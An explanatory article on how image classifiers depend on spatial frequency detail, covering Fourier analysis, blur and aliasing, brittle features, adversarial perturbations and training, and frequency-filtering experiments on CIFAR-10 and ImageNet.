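# How image classifiers depend on fine detail: frequency sensitivity, brittle features, adversarial robustness and privacy

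## Spatial frequency, blurring and downsampling

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. Their accuracy often drops when a picture is blurred or shrunk, even if a person would still recognize the object immediately. Researchers describe these changes in terms of spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness varies across an image, measured here in cycles per image. Low frequencies make up coarse structure, such as the gradient of a sky or the dark mass of a dog against grass, while high frequencies make up fine detail, such as fur, sharp outlines and camera sensor noise.

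Most of the experiments use convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small learned filters across the image, layer after layer. A common example is ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and learns which ones to combine. The standard model ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters and divides a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of patches. The CIFAR-10 dataset contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. The ImageNet dataset, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks mostly receive them at 224×224 pixels.

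### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, each with its own direction and spacing. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes the transform as a change of basis. It neither adds nor loses information, and the inverse transform returns the original image exactly.

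For an image I of N×N pixels, the wave that completes u cycles across the width and v cycles down the height has the coefficient

F(u, v) = Σ I(x, y) · exp(−2πi(ux + vy)/N),

where the sum runs over all pixels (x, y) and i is the square root of −1. The spatial frequency of this wave is √(u² + v²) cycles per image. The coefficient is a complex number, which Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, write in the usual way as ρ·exp(iφ). Here ρ is the amplitude, the strength of the wave, and φ is the phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The coefficient at u = v = 0 is the sum of all pixel values and so sets the average brightness. In a colour image each of the three colour channels has its own transform.

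A pattern of four cycles across a 224-pixel image has a crest every 56 pixels. Moving it 14 pixels to the right changes its phase by a quarter of a cycle and leaves its amplitude unchanged.

Some experiments instead use the discrete cosine transform, which builds the image from cosine waves alone. Its coefficients are real numbers, so they have a sign but no freely varying phase. JPEG compression applies this transform to blocks of 8×8 pixels and stores the fine waves less precisely than the coarse ones. The transform's index counts half cycles, so coefficient number 20 across a full image corresponds to 10 cycles per image. Cutoffs from the two transforms therefore need converting before they can be compared.

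### Amplitude and phase

The phase of a coefficient matters much more to a human viewer than its amplitude. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, took two pictures, combined the phases of each with the amplitudes of the other, and transformed the results back into images. Each hybrid looked like the picture that had supplied the phases. When they kept a picture's true phases but set every amplitude to the same value, much of the original remained visible against a noisy background. It did not when they kept the true amplitudes and set every phase to zero. They judged only a handful of pictures by eye, but the demonstration is easy to repeat, and Ricci and colleagues show the same effect with a bird and a snake from ImageNet.

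At the edge between a dark object and a bright background, waves of many frequencies all pass from dark to bright at the same place, and their phases determine that alignment. Shifting an image changes only its phases, as Oppenheim and Lim point out, so the amplitudes contain no information about where anything is. When every phase is zero, all the waves have a crest at the same point, and the image becomes a bright spot surrounded by haze. According to Ricci and colleagues, in images whose statistics are the same at every position, amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and phases carry the higher-order correlations that encode edges.

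Phase can even be enough to recover the whole picture. Oppenheim and Lim reconstructed a 128×128-pixel image from its phases by alternately imposing the known phases and the known borders of the picture. After 50 rounds, the result was visually indistinguishable from the original except for an overall brightness scale. The method needs very accurate phases and fails for certain symmetrical signals.

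Phase does not always dominate. If a texture's amplitude is concentrated in a few frequencies, as in a regular weave, the hybrid can resemble the picture that supplied the amplitudes, according to *Amplitude swapping* in the documentation for the image analysis package ImagePhaseCongruency. The choice of amplitudes also matters. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes a problem with experiments that combine a picture's phases with the amplitudes of the average training image. Averaging thousands of photographs largely cancels the fine waves, because their crests fall in different places. Substituting those amplitudes therefore removes fine detail from the picture, so the experiment tests the effect of blurring instead of phase.

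Networks do not respond to these hybrids as people do. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) swapped phases between nearly 2,500 pairs of ImageNet pictures and tested the hybrids on two networks with Fourier transforms built into their layers. The networks chose the phase donor's class only about 14% of the time. When Yıldırım made a corresponding swap among the networks' internal activations, the figure rose above 70%. The other 86% of predictions on the pixel hybrids could match the amplitude donor or neither donor, so the low figure does not show that the networks followed amplitude. The hybrids were also noisy and unlike the networks' training images.

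Training also changes the balance between amplitude and phase. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. During training, they tested it on patches with phases swapped between the two classes. Early on, the swap made almost no difference, so the network was using amplitudes alone. Later, it performed worse on the swapped patches than on the unswapped ones, so it had begun to use phase.

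### How power falls with frequency

Low-frequency waves in a photograph are generally much stronger than high-frequency ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the amplitudes of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found them concentrated at low frequencies. A wave's power, the square of its amplitude, is roughly proportional to 1/f^α, where f is its frequency and α is close to 2.

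Measured values of α vary somewhat with the pictures and the method. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) gives 2.1 for CIFAR-10 and 2.05 for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64×64 pixels. *The Shape of Events* (2026) gives 2.46 for ImageNet, fitted only between 2% and 25% of the maximum frequency. Doubling the frequency divides the power by 4 if the exponent α is 2, and by about 5.5 if it is 2.46. A wave at 64 cycles per image then has between 1/256 and about 1/900 of the power of a wave at 4 cycles.

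These ratios compare single waves, but there are many more fine waves than coarse ones, so fine detail has considerable total power even though each fine wave is weak. The number of waves between f and 2f grows with the square of f. If α is exactly 2, this growth offsets the fall in power per wave, and every band from f to 2f contains the same total power. If α is 2.46, each doubling of f reduces the power in the band by about 27%.

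Because the spectrum of a photograph is steep, a disturbance that spreads evenly over all frequencies, such as random pixel noise, is small relative to the photograph's coarse waves and large relative to its fine ones. Yin and colleagues therefore treat pixel noise as a high-frequency corruption, although in absolute terms it is equally strong at all frequencies.

### Filters and blur

A filter strengthens or weakens waves according to their frequency. The ideal low-pass filter keeps the coefficients for frequencies below a chosen cutoff, sets the rest to zero and transforms the result back into an image. The ideal high-pass filter does the same for frequencies above a cutoff. High-pass filtering removes an image's average brightness and coarse structure, and what remains is so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale it to make it visible in print.

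Papers use different cutoff shapes. A circle in the (u, v) plane treats all directions alike, but Yin and colleagues use a square of width B, centred on zero frequency for the low-pass filter. On CIFAR-10, a width of 15 keeps horizontal and vertical waves of up to 7 cycles per image, and diagonal waves of up to nearly 10. Besides removing detail, an abrupt cutoff of either shape adds faint ripples, absent from ordinary photographs, alongside sharp edges.

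Gaussian blur is gentler. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve of width σ. Averaging of this kind acts on each wave separately: the wave keeps its frequency and its phase, and only its amplitude shrinks. The fraction that survives is

exp(−2π²σ²f²),

where f is now in cycles per pixel. To convert, divide cycles per image by the width of the image in pixels.

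On a 224-pixel image, a wave of 28 cycles per image has f = 28/224 = 0.125. With a blur of σ = 1.5 pixels, the exponent is −2π² × 2.25 × 0.0156, or about −0.69, so about 50% of the amplitude survives. Doubling the frequency to 56 cycles quadruples the exponent to −2.78 and leaves about 6%.

| Cycles per image | Pixels per cycle | Amplitude left | Power left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | 96% | 92% |
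| 14 | 16 | 84% | 71% |
| 28 | 8 | 50% | 25% |
| 56 | 4 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 112 | 2 | 0.002% | practically none |

A blur therefore has no single cutoff. It leaves some of the amplitude at 56 cycles per image, which a network could in principle detect, whereas an ideal filter with a cutoff at 50 would remove all of it. The effect also depends on image size. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide, the same σ of 1.5 pixels halves the amplitude at 4 cycles per image, a frequency low enough that it may contribute to the object's outline. A blur that is mild for ImageNet is severe for CIFAR-10, which is the reason for measuring frequency in cycles per image.

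### Downsampling and aliasing

Downsampling an image means representing it with fewer pixels. Doing this properly involves averaging neighbouring pixels, then keeping only some of the results. A typical way to halve an image's size, given in a Georgia Tech lecture, is to apply a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel and then keep every second pixel in each direction.

The averaging is necessary because a grid of pixels cannot represent detail above a certain frequency. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, samples determine a signal completely only if the sampling rate is more than twice the highest frequency in it. Half the sampling rate is called the Nyquist limit. For an image, this is half the number of pixels along a side, so the limit is 112 cycles for a width of 224 pixels, 56 cycles after the width is halved, and 16 cycles for an image of CIFAR-10 size. Experimenters often enlarge a shrunken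 image again to fit a network's input, but this adds pixels without restoring the frequencies above the smaller image's limit.

Waves above the limit do not simply vanish when the averaging is left out. They turn into coarser waves that were never in the scene. This is aliasing, which Zhu (2025), in *Sampling and Convolution*, describes as high frequencies masquerading as low ones. Consider vertical stripes with a period of 3 pixels, one bright column followed by two dark ones:

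1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1

Keeping every second value gives 1 0 0 1 0 0 1. The remaining bright values come from columns 0, 6 and 12 of the original, so the stripes appear 6 original pixels apart, twice the true spacing. The stripes have a frequency of 1/3 cycle per pixel and the new sampling rate is 1/2 sample per pixel, so the false pattern appears at the difference, 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 cycle per pixel. The University of Toronto course notes *Sampling Issues* include a similar case, in which a signal at five sixths of the sampling rate appears at one sixth of it.

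To prevent this, Zhu recommends removing all frequencies above half the new sampling rate before sampling. Practical methods do so only approximately. The simplest, averaging each pair of neighbouring columns, still leaves half the amplitude of the false stripes in this example. The Gaussian of σ = 1 pixel leaves about 11%, but it also removes about 70% of the amplitude at the new Nyquist limit and nearly as much just below it, where the smaller picture could have kept the detail. Stronger averaging reduces false patterns further but removes more real detail. Two programs that shrink the same photograph to the same size can therefore give a classifier noticeably different inputs. Many networks also reduce the resolution of their internal signals from layer to layer, which can cause aliasing again.

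### From lost detail to brittle features

Image classifiers lose accuracy when blurring or downsampling removes fine detail. This has encouraged the inference that classifiers rely on that detail and that it is brittle, which would explain why they are so easy to fool and why they leak information about their training images.

Yin and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It classified 96% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 73% when the images were blurred with a Gaussian filter, averaged over five blur strengths.

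Yin and colleagues also trained and tested networks on severely high-pass-filtered ImageNet pictures. People could barely see anything in these pictures, but accuracy still reached about 50%. This result supports the case that classifiers rely on fine detail, since fine detail evidently contains a good deal of information about the class. However, it doesn't show whether a network trained on ordinary photographs depends on that information, because these networks had only fine detail to learn from.

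Brittle features are patterns that help a classifier predict the class but stop doing so, or begin to mislead it, after a small change to the image. Yin and colleagues attribute the fragility of classifiers to such patterns, and faint high-frequency detail seems an obvious candidate. It would also explain adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that an attacker computes to make a given classifier err. Yin and colleagues argue, however, that an attacker who searched the low frequencies would easily find errors there too. Many researchers have supposed that adversarial perturbations lie mainly at high frequencies, and several therefore proposed JPEG compression as a defence, but it failed.

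Fitting fine detail could also compromise privacy, because a photograph's finest detail, down to its sensor noise, is unique to it. A classifier that fitted such detail during training might respond differently to its training images than to new ones. An outsider could then use its outputs to infer whether a particular image, such as a medical scan, was in the training set. This attack is called membership inference, and *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* tests whether separating an image into frequency bands makes it more effective.

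## What makes a feature brittle

Whether a feature is brittle depends on which changes to the image are allowed. Most studies follow research on adversarial perturbations, which usually allows any change below a fixed size.

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that an attacker adds to x so that the classifier assigns x + δ to a wrong class.

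Two measures of the size of a change to an image are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and a typical limit is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) limited it to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values (32×32 pixels in three colours). A change of that size spread evenly over the image would alter each value by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. This is a little over two brightness steps, which a person would hardly notice.

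The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how the classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, varies with each pixel value. The attacker then adjusts all the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss, shrinks the total change back to ε if it is larger, and repeats these steps, typically 10 to 100 times. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class and lowers the loss for that class instead.

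Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the training procedure. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write its goal as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss, y for the correct label and E for the average over the training data. In practice, the training program attacks the current network on each batch of images and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The method works, but it lowers ordinary accuracy. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none under attack with ε = 0.5. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 achieved 90.8% and 70.9%.

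### A worked example

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with an artificial problem simple enough to solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. We use d = 100 and η = 0.3.

A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 62% of the time. The average of all 100 weak features still has mean 0.3y, but its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. Zero is three standard deviations from the mean, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

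Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. When y is +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.6. Their average then has mean −0.3 and the same standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature falls from 1 to 0.4 at worst and keeps its sign, so it is still right 95% of the time.

The necessary change is 6/√d for d weak features, so it shrinks as the number of features grows. A change of 0.6 is not small relative to a standard deviation of 1, but with 10,000 weak features the necessary change is only 0.06. Photographs have thousands of pixel values, so they could contain class information that is very faint at each pixel but reliable when combined across all of them.

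No other way of combining the features avoids the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the strong feature is 95% reliable, a classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its error rate on ordinary data. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it learns from. The theorem applies only to this artificial distribution. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may well exist for photographs, since people seem to come close. Tsipras and colleagues argue that networks might still use brittle features, because ordinary training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label.

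### The formal definitions

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

which means that it correlates with the label. It is γ-robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change to each image:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

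A useful feature is non-robust, or brittle, if it fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0. Under this strict definition, the feature must mislead the classifier on average when attacked, but many researchers also use the term for features that only stop helping.

In the worked example, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.9 on ordinary data and 0.3 under attack, so it is robustly useful. The average of the weak features, scaled to variance 1, is nearly as good on ordinary data, with a usefulness of about 0.95, but this falls to about −0.95 under attack. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.2, the average would keep a usefulness of about 0.32 and would also be robustly useful. Whether a feature is brittle therefore depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

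The definition covers two classes. For more than two, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature for one class non-robust if a small adversarial perturbation makes it correlate with another class instead.

### Two experiments with altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain brittle features by changing the training images but not the training procedure. Their first experiment tried to remove these features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations in its second-to-last layer as it had for the original. They gave the new image the original's label. The new image contained the features that the adversarially trained network used, but its other features came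 from the random starting image and so had no connection with the label. They then trained an ordinary network on the new images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

| Training images and method | Unmodified test images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
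| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images built with the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images built with the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust network's images gave a network considerable resistance to attack, though much less than adversarial training did. The control images mostly looked like their random starting images, so their labels seemed wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of normal test images correctly.

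The second experiment isolated the brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues attacked each training image, within a limit of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and used that class as the label. They chose the wrong class at random in one version and always used the next class in the list in the other, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

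With random labels, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes. With the shifted labels, accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

The version with shifted labels is more informative because the two kinds of feature lead to different answers. A network that had learned from the visible animals would call a test photograph of a deer a "dog", while one that had learned from the tiny perturbations would call it a "deer". On CIFAR-10, the network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change when an image is altered slightly, the figures were 5.8% for the true class and 65.5% for the shifted class.

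On this account, a perturbation computed for one network often fools another because both have learned similar brittle features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the original network's perturbations.

### Objections and replies

The perturbations may not have contained only brittle features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images, using only provably robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images, so the perturbations had also introduced faint traces of robust features. Goh compares this figure with a total of 88%, but that matches the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak is proportionally larger than the comparison suggests.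 With shifted labels, the linear classifier's accuracy was only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh accepts that brittle features probably explain most of the 43.7%.

Alternatively, the new network may merely have copied the old one. Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) describes the experiment as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the effect also occurs between different network designs, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's parameters. It could be copying the old network's features, but that is their own hypothesis, and it would produce a useful classifier only if those features predicted the classes of real photographs.

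In the most substantial challenge, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran built perturbations without useful features. The method lowers one target network's loss for a wrong class while keeping the loss of ten other networks low for the correct class. The resulting changes mainly exploit the peculiarities of the target network. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels on CIFAR-10.

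| Perturbation | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Retrained network gives true class | Retrained network gives shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring perturbations fooled the network they targeted almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs. Adversarial perturbations can therefore exist without brittle features in the data. The standard perturbations had a weaker effect here than in the original experiment. Under the L∞ limit, the retrained network gave the shifted class more often than the true one, so whether a network relies more on brittle features than on visible ones depends on how the experimenter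 computes the perturbations.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset of nearly uniform black or white squares with 10% wrong labels. A simple classifier could separate the two colours even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image, so overfitting caused the fragility in this case.

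Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing a network's errors will not remove its vulnerability as long as the data also contain useful brittle features. They say they never claimed that brittle features cause all adversarial perturbations. Their claim is narrower than the original paper's title suggests, and the experiments support it well. They add that the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to transfer supports the link between transfer and shared features.

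The experiments support the existence of useful brittle features better than the definition describes them. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has brittle features under it. For any robust feature, one can define another with the same values on all the images that occur but different values on slightly altered versions. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a related construction that adds a useless but easily changed term to a robust feature. The sum still predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the useless term. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such combinations but argue that these cannot explain their results. If the features were such combinations, the perturbation in the experiment with shifted labels would have reversed only the useless term, and the new network would have learned to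 associate the robust part with the wrong label.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* later extended the account to medical images, while *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) limited it by separating perturbations that use brittle features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposed a different cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another. Interference could explain perturbations like Nakkiran's, but this account must also explain how a network can learn to classify real photographs from perturbations alone.

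*Natural Jammers* (2026) summarizes two further limits. Only some brittle features cause the errors under attack, according to work from 2021, and brittle features help networks trained on labels but not networks trained in other ways, according to work from 2023. The paper itself identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that brittle features mislead the standard networks on these images.

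### Class information in barely visible detail

None of these experiments shows what the brittle features look like. High-frequency detail remains a candidate, because Yin and colleagues obtained roughly 50% accuracy on high-pass-filtered ImageNet pictures, where guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. However, they also obtained over 30% with networks trained and tested on pictures so heavily low-pass-filtered that only blobs of colour remained. Networks can therefore use patterns that a person cannot interpret at both ends of the frequency spectrum.

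Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show eight CIFAR-10 images, each split into low- and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images correctly classified each original and its high-frequency part, although a person could barely make anything out in the high-frequency part. It misclassified the low-frequency part, which looked almost the same as the original. Wang and colleagues selected these eight images, so the examples show only that such cases occur. They found far fewer cases when they split images by singular value decomposition instead of by frequency.

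Wang and colleagues also trained networks on one part of the spectrum and tested them on ordinary images. Training on frequencies up to 4 cycles per image gave 61.7% accuracy, and raising the cutoff to 16 gave 77.1%. Training on the frequencies above the cutoff gave only 9% to 20%, depending on the cutoff, even though the networks fitted at least 94% of their training images. These scores are not directly comparable with the 50% reported by Yin and colleagues, who filtered their test images as well. The ordinary images used by Wang and colleagues contained strong coarse waves that the networks had not seen in training. The low scores therefore show that what a network learns from fine detail alone transfers poorly to whole images, but they don't show that the detail contains little class information.

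In an earlier study, *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) used much milder filtering. They removed everything above 11 cycles per image from CIFAR-10 pictures, which left the objects easy to recognize. A 200-layer network trained on ordinary images misclassified 5.2% of ordinary test images and 23.4% of the filtered ones. They also trained a network on images that were all missing the same randomly chosen tenth of frequencies. It misclassified 5.9% of test images with the same deletions and 34.2% of the low-pass-filtered ones.

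Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn the surface statistics of a dataset instead of abstract concepts. In their experiments, a network trained on low-pass-filtered images had an error rate of 6.4% on ordinary test images, about one percentage point more than the network trained on ordinary images. Training on ordinary and filtered images together reduced the error on low-pass-filtered images from 23.4% to 7.3%. The task therefore required little of the fine detail, even though removing it badly disrupted a network trained with it. Part of that disruption may come from the unfamiliar look of the filtered images.

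### Brittle does not mean high-frequency

The formal definition of a brittle feature refers only to the feature's correlation with the label before and after a permitted change, not to human vision or frequency. But writers often treat "brittle", "invisible to people" and "high-frequency" as near-synonyms. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, explains "non-robust" as meaning that people cannot recognize the features, and suggests that one reason may be that people cannot grasp high-frequency patterns.

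High-frequency features and brittle features overlap because the fine waves in a photograph are weak, so a small perturbation can cancel or reverse many of them. Class information in those waves is therefore often brittle under an L2 limit. The brittleness comes from the waves' weakness rather than their frequency, however, and high-frequency patterns can be strong while low-frequency patterns can be faint.

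The sharp outline of a dark object against a bright background is a strong pattern with substantial high-frequency content. Suppose the brightness changes by 0.6 across an outline 60 pixels long in a CIFAR-10 image. Bringing one pixel on each side to the midpoint along the whole outline, in all three colours, changes 360 values by 0.3 each. The L2 size of this change is 0.3 × √360, or about 5.7, which is more than eleven times the usual limit of 0.5, and it would only soften the edge. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker could reduce the step from 0.6 to about 0.54. The outline is thus fairly stable under small perturbations, although an ordinary blur, which falls outside these limits, would remove its sharpness.

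A uniform colour cast is at the opposite end of the spectrum, at zero frequency, but it can also be a brittle feature. Suppose the pictures in one class are on average 0.01 redder than the midpoint between two classes, and those in the other class are 0.01 less red. Changing the red value of all 1,024 pixels by c has an L2 size of 32c, so a limit of 0.5 allows a shift of about 0.016, which is enough to reverse the difference. Average redness would be a poor predictor by itself, because photographs vary in redness by much more than this, but it could contribute to a decision as each weak feature does in the worked example.

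Some patterns have no characteristic frequency. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment with handwritten digits in which the position of a single added pixel revealed the correct digit. A network trained on these images performs poorly on images without the pixel. An isolated pixel contains waves of all frequencies at equal strength, so it is neither a low-frequency nor a high-frequency pattern.

Whether a feature is brittle depends on which alterations are allowed. Fog, for example, mainly affects low frequencies and can change pixel values far more than an adversarial limit allows. In tests by Yin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, simulated fog lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.3% to 90.0%, averaged over five fog strengths, and an adversarially trained network's from 87.3% to 72.6%. Adversarial training had discouraged features that small pixel changes could reverse, but the remaining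 features were more vulnerable to fog.

Disturbances with the same frequencies can destroy different features. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that matched fog's strength at each frequency. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network trained without the noise.

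## What a filtering test can show about a classifier

A filtering test removes a band of frequencies from a set of images and measures how a classifier's accuracy changes. Researchers use these tests to study information, sensitivity and reliance, which are easy to confuse. Information is what the band itself reveals about the class. Sensitivity is how much disturbing or removing the band changes a fixed network's output. Reliance is how much the network's correct answers depend on the information in the band, excluding any effect of the altered image looking unusual.

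To measure how much information a frequency band carries, researchers train a network on filtered images and test it on images filtered in the same way. Measuring a network's sensitivity to the band takes only a trained network and altered test images. Measuring its reliance on the band is harder, because removing the band's information also makes the image unlike any the network was trained on.

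### Sensitivity without reliance

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs using two numbers. The first describes the coarse shape and is +2 for cats and −2 for dogs. The second measures the strength of the fine detail and is 5.5 for cats and 4.5 for dogs. The classifier subtracts 5, the average strength, from the detail number, adds the shape number, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An ordinary cat scores 2.5 and an ordinary dog −2.5.

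A low-pass filter that reduces the strength of the detail to zero changes these scores to −3 and −7. The classifier now answers "dog" every time, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Yet it can tell cats from dogs without any information from the detail. If every picture had the average strength of 5, the detail would contain no information about the class, but the scores would be 2 and −2 and the classifier would still be right every time. It fails on filtered pictures because a strength of zero is far outside the range it was built for and counts as overwhelming evidence for a dog.

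In this example, the detail is highly informative and the classifier is highly sensitive to it, but its correct answers don't depend on it.

A classifier can also leave useful information in an image unused. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, removed the coarse waves, up to about 7 cycles per image, from MNIST's handwritten digits. A ResNet-18 trained on the remaining detail correctly classified 98.7% of test digits filtered the same way. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary digits correctly classified only 15.7% of the filtered test digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Disturbing the fine waves of ordinary digits also had little effect on networks trained on them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that these networks mostly use low frequencies, even though the fine detail is almost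 sufficient by itself.

### The low-pass CIFAR-10 experiment

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also made a low-pass version of CIFAR-10. They applied the discrete cosine transform to each 32×32 image and kept only the 16×16 lowest-frequency coefficients, a quarter of the total. This leaves horizontal and vertical waves of up to 7.5 cycles per image. They trained three convolutional architectures separately on the original and filtered images, then tested every network on both versions.

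| Network | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on low-pass | Trained on low-pass, tested on originals | Trained on low-pass, tested on low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% | 88.51% |

The normally trained DenseNet-121 lost almost 66 percentage points of accuracy on the filtered images. However, the same design trained on filtered images classified 88.51% of them correctly, so the filtered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them. On the original images, this second network was only about 3 points less accurate than the normally trained one, although it had never seen fine detail during training.

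Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain the asymmetry by where each network places its decision boundaries, the borders between regions of possible images that it assigns to different classes. In a network trained on ordinary images, a change in fine detail can move an image across a boundary. Removing the detail is a large change of this kind, so it often moves the image into the region of another class. Training on low-pass images doesn't require such boundaries, so adding detail rarely changes the resulting network's answer.

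Jo and Bengio had found the same asymmetry on CIFAR-10 with a milder filter, and also on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. A 200-layer network trained on ordinary SVHN images misclassified 1.9% of ordinary test images and 8.3% of low-pass-filtered ones. When trained on filtered images, it misclassified 3.6% of ordinary images and 4.9% of filtered ones. It therefore did better on the originals than on the kind of image it had trained on, as did all three designs in the table above.

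These results don't show that the normally trained networks ignored fine detail. In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 57.3% of the high-pass test images correctly. After 30 more passes through the low-pass images alone, its accuracy on the high-pass images fell to 10.0%, the rate expected from guessing. Another 30 passes through the mixture restored it to 59.1%. Networks therefore seem to stop responding to a frequency band when it no longer helps them in training, which suggests that a network sensitive to a band has learned something from it.

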